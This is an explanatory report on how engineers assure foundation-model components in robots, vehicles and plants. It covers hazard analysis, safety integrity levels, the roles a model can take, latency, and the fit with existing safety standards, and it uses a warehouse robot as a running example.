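# Assuring AI components built on foundation models in safety-critical physical systems

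## What does it mean to assure a safety-critical machine?

A safety-critical physical system is a machine or plant whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor, a car or a factory press. The company that builds one has to convince regulators, certifiers and customers that the risk is acceptable. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the traditional standard, which requires engineers to have a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and why anyone should believe that they did all this correctly.

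Until the 1980s, electromechanical relays performed the logic in protective systems, as the engineering professor Mary Ann Lundteigen recounts in *Functional Safety* (2026). Many engineers distrusted the programmable controllers that replaced them, because software was harder to inspect, could hide a fault for a long time, and was too easy to change. Industry responded with IEC 61508, an international standard first published in 1998, which allows software in protective systems if its makers develop it with enough discipline. Foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots and a growing number of robots, raise the same concerns. The standard's approach suits them poorly, because engineers can't read a foundation model line by line as they can a controller's program.

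### A robot and a worker in an aisle

Suppose a wheeled robot carries goods through a warehouse at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, in aisles where people also work. A foundation model receives camera images and an order ("take this box to packing station 3") and chooses which aisle to use, how fast to drive and when to wait. The integrator is the company that builds the model into the robot and is responsible for the robot's safety. Its customer runs 100 of these robots for 5,000 hours a year each. These figures are illustrative, but this type of machine is common enough to have its own safety standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *ISO 3691-4:2023* (EVS, 2023), lists the "autonomous mobile robot" as an example of such a truck.

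The integrator begins with hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk, sets the order of the work, which Lundteigen (2026) describes in *Machine Safety*. First the integrator defines the machine's limits: where it runs, who comes near it, how long it lasts, and what misuse is reasonably foreseeable, such as someone riding on it. Then people who know the machine's design and operation work together through a checklist of hazard types to find what can go wrong during normal running, cleaning, repair and start-up.

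One entry on the resulting list will be that the robot is moving toward a worker who is closer than its stopping distance. If its sensors and controller need 0.3 seconds to react, the robot, moving at 1.5 m/s, covers 0.45 m before it begins to brake. Braking at 1.5 m/s² takes another v²/2a = 0.75 m, so the robot needs 1.2 m to stop. That is enough only if the worker stands still. A worker walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.95 m in the 1.3 seconds it takes to stop, so the sensors would have to detect her 3.15 m away.

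The distinction appears in the rules. The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, since replaced, required trucks to stop before contact with a stationary person but expressly excluded a person stepping into the truck's path, as quoted in *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023). A truck could meet that clause and still hit someone who came out from behind a rack. The integrator has to address that remaining risk elsewhere in the analysis.

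*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) follows the same kind of chain for a farm robot that treats crops with ultraviolet light strong enough to injure people. In the hazardous scenario, a worker approaches from the side as the robot reaches the end of a row, the robot detects the worker at less than 3.6 m, and the light turns off too late. The analysis rates the harm as critical and the event as probable, and relies on the detection system to cut that probability by a factor of ten.

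### From risk to a required integrity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. When the risk is too high, ISO 12100 ranks the remedies. Safer design comes first. For example, the integrator could pad the robot's front, keep its routes away from people, or halve its speed, which cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Protective devices come next, followed by warnings and training.

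If the collision risk is still too high after the design changes, the integrator specifies a safety function, a function that must work to keep a hazard from causing harm. Here it is "detect a person in the path and stop before contact", and it runs from the sensor through the logic to the brakes. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a German testing and certification company, singles out braking and the detection of people as what such vehicles' safety functions rely on.

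The function has to bring the robot to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent and which the system can reach and hold after a failure. For this robot, that means standing still with the brakes on. European machinery rules apply the same idea to wireless control. Lundteigen notes that a machine controlled this way must stop automatically if it does not receive the correct signal. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, and even for a slow robot, standing still does not help a worker it has already pinned against a rack.

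IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508, turns the risk estimate into a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade for how dependable a safety function must be. For the robot's stopping function, the integrator might score severity at 3 of 4 (a broken limb), exposure at 5 of 5 (people are in the aisle every hour), the chance of the event at 3 of 5 ("possible") and the chance of dodging it at 3 on a scale where 5 means impossible. The last three add up to 11. In the standard's matrix, as Lundteigen reproduces it, severity 3 and a sum of 11 give SIL 2. With severity at 4, for death or the loss of an arm, the same sum gives SIL 3. The result depends on scores that people choose, so to justify SIL 2 here the integrator would have to show that a loaded robot at 1.5 m/s would break a leg and not crush a chest.

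Each level has a numerical target, which IEC 61508 defines in two ways. For functions that work continuously or face a demand once a year or more, the target limits dangerous failures per hour. For functions that face a demand less than once a year, it limits the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or high demand) | The upper limit as one failure in | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) |
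|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The last column applies to a reactor's emergency shutdown. If the shutdown fails on 1 demand in 200 and is needed once a year, Lundteigen's calculation gives one hazardous event in 200 years. The robot meets people in its path many times a day, so the hourly limit applies. The fleet runs 500,000 hours a year, so at the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the stopping function would fail dangerously about once every two years across the fleet. Whether that failure hurts anyone depends on whether a person walks into the aisle before someone notices the fault.

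IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3. Lundteigen suspects this is because people work so closely with machines that nobody could keep human error rare enough for SIL 4.

### Random and systematic faults

The hourly figures cover only some failures. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a page by a maker of safety equipment, lists them as limits on dangerous *random hardware* failures. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, distinguishes random hardware errors from systematic ones, in wording quoted by *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Random hardware errors occur unpredictably over a part's life and "follow a probability distribution". Systematic errors are "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change in the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes them.

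Engineers know how to deal with random faults: they collect failure data and add spare parts. Say a laser scanner fails dangerously, without anyone noticing, at a rate λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Fit two, either of which can stop the robot, and inspect them every T hours. The formula that Lundteigen gives for the pair is

PFH = ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

where PFH is the rate of dangerous failures per hour and β is the share of failures that strike both scanners at once, through heat or dust for example. With yearly inspection (T = 8,760 hours) and β at 5%, the pair comes out at about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, nearly twenty times better than one scanner and inside the SIL 3 band. Almost all of what is left comes from the second term, the shared failures.

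A systematic fault falls entirely under the second term. If a programmer gave the safety controller the wrong braking distance, both channels would use the same wrong number and brake too late every time. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that measuring software by random failure is technically infeasible and distracts from the design problems that cause its failures. IEC 61508 handles such faults by requiring developers to work rigorously: they write down what the software must do, build it in small modules in a restricted programming language, and check each stage against the one before. The requirements increase with the level; for instance, automated checking of error-prone language features is added at SIL 3. Lundteigen gives this as a reason for having levels at all, since a failure rate does not specify how to write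 software and does not count every kind of failure. A claim of "SIL 2" therefore rests partly on a calculation and partly on how carefully the developers worked.

### What a foundation model is

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. It is built around a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on numbers called weights, often billions of them. A computer sets the weights during training. It gives the network an example (a sentence with its next word hidden, or a picture and its caption), compares the output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge collection of text and images. Developers can then adapt the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which for a robot may be recordings of people driving it well, or by putting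 instructions in the input and leaving the weights unchanged.

The integrator can run such a model on the robot's own computer or call it through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request a service from another. With an API, the robot sends its images and its order over a network to the provider's computers, which run the model and return an action. The integrator does not have the model's weights or the software that serves them. If the answer takes a second, a robot at full speed travels 1.5 m while waiting, which is more than its stopping distance.

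Wherever the model runs, the computer and software that execute it can have familiar defects, which *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) leaves to existing standards such as IEC 61508. The paper treats the errors of the trained model itself separately, and these are harder to deal with. If nearly all the workers in the robot's training images stand upright in bright vests, the model may mistake a man kneeling in dark overalls for a sack of stock. Nothing has broken or worn out, and all 100 robots carry the same weights, so any of them could make the same mistake. Cross-checking with a second copy of the model would hardly help, because the two copies would share nearly all their failures (β is close to 1).

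This looks like a systematic fault. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reaches that view from IEC 61508, which generally treats software faults as systematic. The faults of a learned system should therefore count as systematic too, with a biased dataset equivalent to a bug, though the survey adds that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* disagrees in part, because all such models are statistical and carry random error as well. Many foundation models do pick their output at random according to probabilities, so the same scene may produce a safe action 99 times and a bad one the hundredth. But the model's weights and settings fix those probabilities, and only a change to the model or its use will alter them, which is very nearly ISO 26262's definition of a systematic error. Engineers can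 still count a model's errors per thousand scenes, but the count is weak evidence about scenes unlike the ones they tried.

### Safety and its neighbours

People often use "safe" to mean other good properties of a machine, such as reliability. Reliability means doing the required job without failing, and a reliable robot can still be dangerous if the job was badly conceived. A robot can also stop for a worker exactly as designed, with every part working, and be hit from behind by a forklift. Khlaaf makes this point against AI developers who equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended. In her example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to get into the right lane for a turn. The separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than 2 m/s².

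Khlaaf defines safety as preventing the system from harming its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from harm by its surroundings, often by an attacker. A single attack can breach both, as when an intruder takes over a robot and drives it at someone.

Average task performance is probably the most tempting substitute, since AI developers already measure it. Suppose the robot runs 20 errands an hour and gets 99.99% of them right. That excellent score still leaves 0.002 wrong errands an hour, which is 2,000 times the SIL 2 ceiling. Most of these errors will be boxes delivered to the wrong station. The safety engineer needs to know how many were near-collisions, which the score does not show.

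### The safety case

The integrator combines all this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the assurance case, a more general form, as a hierarchy in which evidence supports small claims, which support larger ones, up to a single top claim. For the robot, the top claim might be that it does not injure workers in this warehouse at up to 1.5 m/s. The claims supporting it would be that the hazard list is complete enough, that the stopping function meets SIL 2 and that the brakes hold on the slipperiest floor in the building. The evidence would include workshop records, failure-rate calculations, code reviews and measured stops with a full load.

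An early design decision determines what the integrator must show about the foundation model. Bloomfield and Rushby report that engineers usually separate the parts that control hazards from those that do the general work, so that the critical parts stay small enough to understand. If a laser scanner and a simple controller have final control of the brakes, the integrator mainly has to show that the model cannot interfere with them or create dangers that they miss. If the robot relies on the model to recognise a person whom the scanner misses, the model is part of the safety function, and the integrator must provide SIL 2 evidence for billions of weights that no one wrote or can review.

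## Where do foundation models sit in robots, vehicles and plants?

The evidence an integrator needs for a foundation model depends on what physical actions the model's output can cause. A model that drafts test cases in an office has no control over the machine, but if a model sends speeds to the wheel motors, the machine can hit someone within a second. From least to most authority, a model can serve as a tool for engineers, an adviser to a human operator, a describer of scenes, a planner that picks from tested skills, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and instructions and outputs movement commands.

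### Models outside the machine

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers use, or could use, foundation models to find contradictions in requirements, draft code, invent test scenarios and locate faults. The models take in documents, code and logs and produce draft documents, code and tests, which an engineer reviews.

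Suppose the warehouse robot's integrator uses a model to write the routine that calculates braking distance, and the routine uses a deceleration of 3 m/s² when the loaded robot manages only 1.5. The routine allows 0.375 m for braking when the loaded robot needs 0.75 m, so all 100 robots start braking 0.375 m too late when loaded. This is a systematic fault in ordinary code, and engineers can find it by normal code review before any robot moves. They are less likely to find it if the same model also writes the tests, because the tests may use 3 m/s² too and would then pass.

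Regulators already require developers of safety-critical software to qualify tools such as compilers, which means showing that the tool can be trusted for the job. Lu and colleagues expect code-writing models to need the strictest category of qualification, because their code might contain bugs. Each new version of a model would have to be qualified again, which is slow and expensive. Industrial plants add practical obstacles. Programmable controllers often use their makers' own languages, so models have few public examples to learn from. Engineers also finish much of this code beside the machine, where they usually have no cloud access, and many companies hesitate to send code outside the company. Lu and colleagues suggest developing much smaller models that run on an engineer's own PC.

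A model used as an adviser works while the machine is in service, but a person decides what to do with its output. Suppose a robot stops in an aisle and the shift supervisor uses a model to find out why. From the fault log, the model suggests dust on the laser scanner, so she wipes the scanner and restarts the robot. If the scanner is actually failing, the robot goes back to work with a damaged safety function. The supervisor is the only check on the model, and she can catch its mistake only if she has another way to find out what is wrong. Advice can also do harm by leaving something out. If a model summarises forty alarms for a chemical plant operator and omits the important one, the summary gives the operator no reason to question it.

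### Models inside the machine

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the models that run as part of a robot into perception, reasoning and action modules. A perception model turns camera images, depth readings and text into a description, and it can name objects it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025) shows developers how to use Google's general-purpose Gemini models to label the objects in a robot's camera feed.

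Other software then decides how to move. If the model labels a kneeling worker as a sack of stock, the route software can work perfectly and still pass him with the clearance it uses for sacks. A laser scanner may still protect him, because it measures the distance to an object regardless of its label. It helps less when the danger depends on what the object is. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle on fire beside a clear lane. The car has room to drive past, but it needs a vision-language model (which handles images and text together) to signal that it should turn round or go another way.

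A planner has more authority, because it decides what the machine does next. Early planning systems gave a language model a fixed library of skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object, and the model turned a request such as "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of those skills. Kim and colleagues also classify Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, as a planner. The warehouse robot's model is mainly a planner too.

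Ordinary software can check a plan before the robot moves. It can reject a skill that is not in the library or a speed above the limit for that aisle, and Kim and colleagues propose a "decision gate" that sends rejected plans back for another attempt. The errors that get through will usually be skills that work correctly but are used at the wrong time. For example, the robot might dock at packing station 3 exactly as tested while someone is reaching into the dock. Testing each skill does not rule out such errors, because skills can be combined in so many ways. With 20 skills and 10 steps there are 20¹⁰ possible plans, about ten trillion, and the robot might carry out each one in many different situations.

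Google's current planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2, where ER stands for "embodied reasoning". *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers list the functions the model may call, and the model calls them as the task requires. In the demonstration, it directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. A planner must also detect when a step is finished, and the published scores for this are modest. ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy. Its average error in timing key events, such as when to stop pouring coffee, was 0.96 seconds. The warehouse robot covers 1.44 m in that time, more than its whole stopping distance.

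ER 2 can also call a VLA as one of its functions. In that case, the planner chooses the task but a second foundation model works out the movement anew each time, so the phrase "tested skills" is no longer accurate.

A VLA's output goes to the motors, or to a simple controller that drives them. Google's RT-2 established this design in 2023. Kim and colleagues describe RT-2 as representing actions as tokens, the small units of text a language model generates, so it produces movements the same way it produces words. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, does something similar. The π series uses a vision-language model to understand the scene and adds a separate "action expert" to produce continuous motion.

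A vision-language-action (VLA) model may not produce a readable plan that a check could reject. In that case, the check has to work on the commands themselves, within one control cycle. It can test speed, force and distance more easily than whether the action makes sense. Kim and colleagues point out that a filter on physical motion cannot tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous. If the integrator fits no check on the commands, a wrong output becomes motion almost immediately.

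Some developers use a second foundation model to check the first. In Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon supervises the robot's decisions, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). Unlike a speed limiter, such a supervisor can judge whether an action makes sense. But two models with similar training may misread the same scene, and the integrator would have to show how often that happens.

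A model can also take on a safety role without being formally assigned one. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person was near and let it resume once the area was clear. An integrator who relied on that behaviour would make the planner part of the safety function, and would need SIL 2 evidence for it.

### Slow reasoning and fast motion

Large models take time to produce each output, and a walking robot cannot wait for them to keep its balance. Developers therefore often pair a large, slow model that interprets the scene with a small, fast one that moves the machine. Figure's *Helix*, an account by a maker of humanoid robots, describes the trade-off this way: vision-language models are general but not fast, and the policies that turn vision into movement are fast but not general. (A policy is the part of a system that maps what the robot senses to what it does.)

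Helix's slow part, System 2, is an onboard vision-language model that updates at 7–9 Hz. In the successor's lower layers, System 1 turns perception into target positions for every joint at 200 Hz and System 0 handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. If the warehouse robot used these rates while moving at 1.5 m/s, it would travel about 0.2 m between System 2's updates, 7.5 mm between System 1's and 1.5 mm between System 0's.

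The information behind a command can be older than the interval between updates. If System 2 runs at 7 Hz and processes one image at a time, each output is based on an image that is already 0.14 seconds old, and System 1 uses that output for another 0.14 seconds until the next one arrives. By then the robot has moved 0.43 m since the camera took the image, and almost all of the 0.3 seconds that the integrator allowed for the robot's reaction has gone. System 1 also receives newer sensor data, so it can correct a grip or a step sooner, but it takes its goal from System 2. If System 2 misclassifies the worker as a sack, System 1, which updates 200 times a second, will steer smoothly toward the wrong goal.

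Learned models have also begun to take over the fastest layer. Figure's System 0 is a neural network with 10 million weights that learned from more than 1,000 hours of human movement, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. Figure says the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An engineer could review that code and trace a stumble to a particular line.

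Planners for longer tasks can be slower still. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that ER 2 handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. That is very roughly one decision a second. Hansen and Xu say that the robot can "think" about its next step while it carries out the current one, so it does not have to pause. The robot is therefore acting on an earlier decision while it works out the next one.

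### On board, in the cloud, or both

Figure runs Helix's vision-language model on the robot. Google has tried several arrangements. A summary of *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on the first VLA in that series, describes a large backbone in the cloud and a small action decoder on the robot. The designers had to split the model this way because it is large and the robot must respond quickly. According to the summary, it is unclear what data passes between the two parts. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, confirmed the hybrid design in The Verge's *Google DeepMind's optimized AI model runs directly on robots*.

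The hybrid design lets the robot use a model too big for its own computer, and the local decoder can react without waiting for the network. But the decoder relies on the backbone to interpret the scene. The integrator needs to know what happens if the connection drops while the robot is carrying a box past a worker, including how long the decoder will keep moving the robot based on old information and what it will do after that.

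In June 2025 Google DeepMind added a version of Gemini Robotics that runs entirely on the robot and needs no data network. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes its successor, which takes images, text and actions as input, outputs actions, and adapts to a new type of robot from fewer than 200 examples. Google offers it only to trusted testers. Parada calls it Google's most efficient VLA but calls the larger model the "most advanced", so an integrator who wants independence from the network probably gives up some capability.

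The newest large model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs on cloud servers, so robots that use it face a delay in processing commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. ER 2 also runs remotely. Google DeepMind (2026) supplies it to other companies through an API and requires no particular hardware.

The launch posts for Gemini Robotics 2 and ER 2 give no update rates or reply times, though Hansen and Xu stress speed, so an integrator would have to measure them. Each extra 0.1 seconds before braking adds 0.15 m to the warehouse robot's stopping distance, and 0.3 m to the distance at which its sensors must detect a worker walking toward it. A planner that only picks the next aisle can tolerate a second or two of delay if something on the robot can stop the robot in the meantime. Whether any safety-critical role can tolerate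 a remote model also depends on who controls the model's version and whether the service stays up.

### How Waymo fits a large model into a car

Waymo addresses the size problem in training, by using a large model that never has to drive to teach smaller ones that do. The large one, the Waymo Foundation Model, has a fast part and a slow part, like the robots' models. The fast part, a "sensor fusion encoder", combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for rapid reactions. The slow part, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and then adapted to its own driving data, interprets rare scenes such as the burning vehicle. Both feed a "world decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the vision-language model does not drive by itself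 because such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness.

Waymo first adapts the foundation model into large "teacher" models for driving, simulating traffic, and criticising the driving. The teachers are too big to run in a car in real time, so Waymo distils them into smaller "students". In distillation, developers run the teacher on many scenes without a time limit and adjust the student's weights until its outputs closely match the teacher's. The student driver has the same overall structure as the foundation model and runs on the car's computer.

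For assurance, the student counts as a new model. It is likely to inherit many of the teacher's mistakes and to add some of its own where it copies the teacher poorly, so good test results for the teacher do not carry over to it. The driver, simulator and critic also share an origin. If the foundation model misreads some type of scene, all three may misread it in the same way, and the simulated tests would then miss the fault. Waymo presents the common origin as a strength, and warns that without a robust critic the driver would be "grading its own homework".

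A separate layer on board checks every path that the student driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. To allow these checks, the model outputs objects and road layout explicitly, alongside the embeddings (long lists of numbers that no person can read) that its parts exchange. Waymo describes the checking layer as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). The layer is therefore more complex than the small controller that the warehouse integrator might put in charge of the brakes, and it needs its own assurance evidence.

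In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, used this design to set the company apart from rivals. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and that relying on a single "end-to-end" system, one network from sensors to steering, introduces risks. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, as Tesla and Wayve do, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo adds the explicit description of the scene and the separate check.

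### What is deployed and what is only demonstrated

Waymo's cars are the clearest case of a foundation model controlling a dangerous machine in ordinary commercial service. They carry paying passengers without a human driver, and by August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles that way. Understanding AI notes that EMMA, an earlier Waymo model with a similar approach, was only a research prototype.

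Robots are further behind. Most of those at work are still industrial machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting, and there are about 5 million of these machines, according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) in *What "Safe Robot" Means*. They call the more versatile AI robots "glitchy". Shipments of humanoids may reach about 82,000 in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024, but shipment figures do not indicate what software the robots run or whether they work near people.

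Gemini Robotics 2.5 has reached a factory pilot. Humanoids made by Apptronik took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how a reasoning model followed the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. Google reports a 96% success rate, which no outside body has verified. UA.News quotes Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, as saying that the remaining 4% of failures will be hard to eliminate. Only Google's partners can use Gemini Robotics 2.5, whereas ER 2 has been open to any developer since July 2026, though this shows only that people can build with it.

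Figure's Helix 02 is a demonstration, shown in a film of a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher and closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The Decoder notes that the dishes are plastic and that Figure doesn't give an error rate or say how many attempts the footage took.

The table sets out the five roles, with published update rates where there are any.

| Role | Where the model runs | Update rate | How an error could injure someone |
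|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering tool | Provider's cloud or an engineer's PC | None during operation | A wrong braking distance goes into every robot |
| Adviser to an operator | Provider's cloud or a site computer | When someone asks | A supervisor restarts a robot whose scanner is failing |
| Perception | On board or in the cloud | 7–9 Hz for scene understanding in Figure's Helix | The robot passes a kneeling worker as closely as it would a sack |
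| Planner | Often in the cloud, as with ER 2 | Very roughly one decision a second for ER 2, inferred from Parada | The robot docks while someone is reaching into the dock |
| VLA | On board, in the cloud, or split between them | 200 Hz for joint targets in Figure's Helix 02 | The robot drives or swings an arm into a person |

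## What do safety standards and regulators require of an AI component?

If the warehouse robot relies on its foundation model to recognise people, an assessor will start with the standards for ordinary software. These include IEC 61508, the car industry's ISO 26262, and DO-178C for aircraft software. Both IEC 61508 and DO-178C set stricter rules for developers as the possible harm grows. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could bring the aircraft down, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

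Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some expressly forbid it, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the final draft of an international report.

### Where a foundation model fails the software standards

One requirement is traceability. Suppose a robot's specification includes "start braking when a person is closer than the stopping distance". Engineers break this into smaller requirements and link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can then follow the links forward to confirm that no requirement was forgotten, and backward to find code that no requirement calls for.

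SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies to the US aviation regulator, explains why this fails for machine learning. Conventional certification assumes that people design software for other people to understand. With a learned model, a machine produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace it directly to what the system is for. No group of weights in the robot's model implements "brake for people", because the same weights also help it to recognise boxes and read signs. Tracing backward from the weights to the requirements is even less useful, because a general-purpose model has many abilities that a warehouse robot never needs, and a reviewer cannot list them all, let alone remove them.

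Developers must also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. If the tests never reach some of the code, either a test is missing or the code shouldn't be there. For example, one rule might make the robot brake if a person is close or the scanner has a fault. At level C, DO-178C requires tests that run every statement, and one test that triggers the brakes would be enough here. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, so it takes a second test in which the robot keeps moving. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes three tests: neither condition true, only the person close, and only the scanner faulty.

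A neural network can easily pass such a check. The program that runs it mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single picture of an empty aisle may execute nearly every line. The integrator could report close to 100% statement coverage without ever testing the model on a picture of a person. Statement coverage is useful for ordinary programs because different pieces of code produce different behaviour, but a neural network's behaviour is encoded in its weights.

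The standards also assume that engineers can know how a program behaves between the inputs they test. Tests of the stopping-distance routine at 0, 0.75 and 1.5 m/s are good evidence of how it behaves at 1.2 m/s, because a reviewer can read the formula and see that nothing strange happens in between. A small 640 × 480 colour image consists of 921,600 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about 2.2 million digits. The model contains no readable formula that would justify reasoning from one image to the next. ISO/IEC make an exception for models that rest on a known scientific relationship between input and output, which engineers can make transparent and sufficiently complete. A curve that predicts braking distance from load might qualify, but no comparable science connects pixels to "a man kneeling in dark overalls".

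The last difficulty is controlling the training data. Developers of conventional software keep records of everything that determines a program's behaviour, down to the compiler version, so that they can rebuild the program exactly and find the cause of a fault. Training data determines much of a learned model's behaviour, so it needs the same control. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) conclude in the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* that the data must at least be representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

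An integrator could show this for a small network that only detects people in warehouses, by recording where each image came from and counting how many workers are kneeling. With a foundation model, the provider has collected most of the data and seldom shares it. The integrator usually controls only the examples it adds for fine-tuning, such as recordings of people driving the robot. Even with full access, the integrator could judge whether the data is complete only with respect to a stated use. Engineers call the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain (ODD), and a general-purpose model has no ODD until someone chooses a specific use for it.

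### Rules for AI in road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. But when the robot mistakes the kneeling man for stock, the camera, the computer and the software may all be working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, addresses this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for conditions that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun or an unusual posture, and then improve the design or restrict where the vehicle may operate. They must also search for dangerous conditions nobody has thought of yet, and give reasons to believe that few remain.

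ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings obtained through sensors and algorithms, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). That includes emergency braking and automated driving, but not an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. The standard's method suits foundation models in one respect, because it assesses behaviour in the world and doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights. However, the developer must search a very large range of situations for those that could lead to unsafe behaviour.

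ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover cases where the system works as built but isn't good enough. It gives developers principles for building an assurance argument specific to their project. It doesn't give a detailed list of requirements that would make an AI system safe, because uses vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. The vehicle-level standards still cover hazard analysis.

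The chapter on data goes furthest beyond conventional practice. Developers analyse how a dataset could make the vehicle unsafe, write requirements for the dataset, design and build it, check the result, and maintain the dataset while the vehicle is in service. For the warehouse robot, an equivalent dataset requirement might be that at least 5% of the images of workers show them kneeling or lying down.

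ISO does not restrict the document to particular AI methods, so a large pre-trained model is in scope. But a carmaker that adapts another company's vision-language model could apply the data chapter in full only to its own fine-tuning data, because someone else gathered the pre-training data for other purposes before the carmaker wrote any requirements. The document also concerns AI inside on-board vehicle systems, so it is a poor fit for a model that runs on a provider's servers.

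### Usage levels and technology classes

The warehouse robot is not a road vehicle, so its integrator would turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which applies to every industry. It came out in 2024 as a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. It grades an AI component on two scales. The usage level describes how the component can affect a safety function, and the technology class describes how far known engineering methods can show that the component is dependable. The level definitions below come from ISO/IEC's final draft, and the robot examples are illustrative.

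| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | The model recognises people whom the scanner misses and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | The model looks for signs of dust in the scanner's signal and reports them |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | The model writes the braking routine |
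| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decision possible | The model drafts documents for engineers to review |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The planner chooses busy aisles, so the scanner has to stop the robot more often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | The model writes messages for a screen, on a separate computer |

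Level C is the most relevant to this robot because its planner chooses routes and speeds, which changes how often the safety system has to act. ISO/IEC gives an AI technique with that effect as an example of level C. If the planner doubles the number of encounters with people, a robot with a hidden scanner fault is about twice as likely to meet someone before a technician finds the fault. An integrator who claims level D for a planner should therefore expect the claim to be challenged, even if the planner has no connection to the brakes.

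Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II AI, but engineers can still identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III AI, they cannot do that either. For components that existing standards do not cover, the report divides the work into three stages (acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs) and has engineers choose the necessary properties at each stage.

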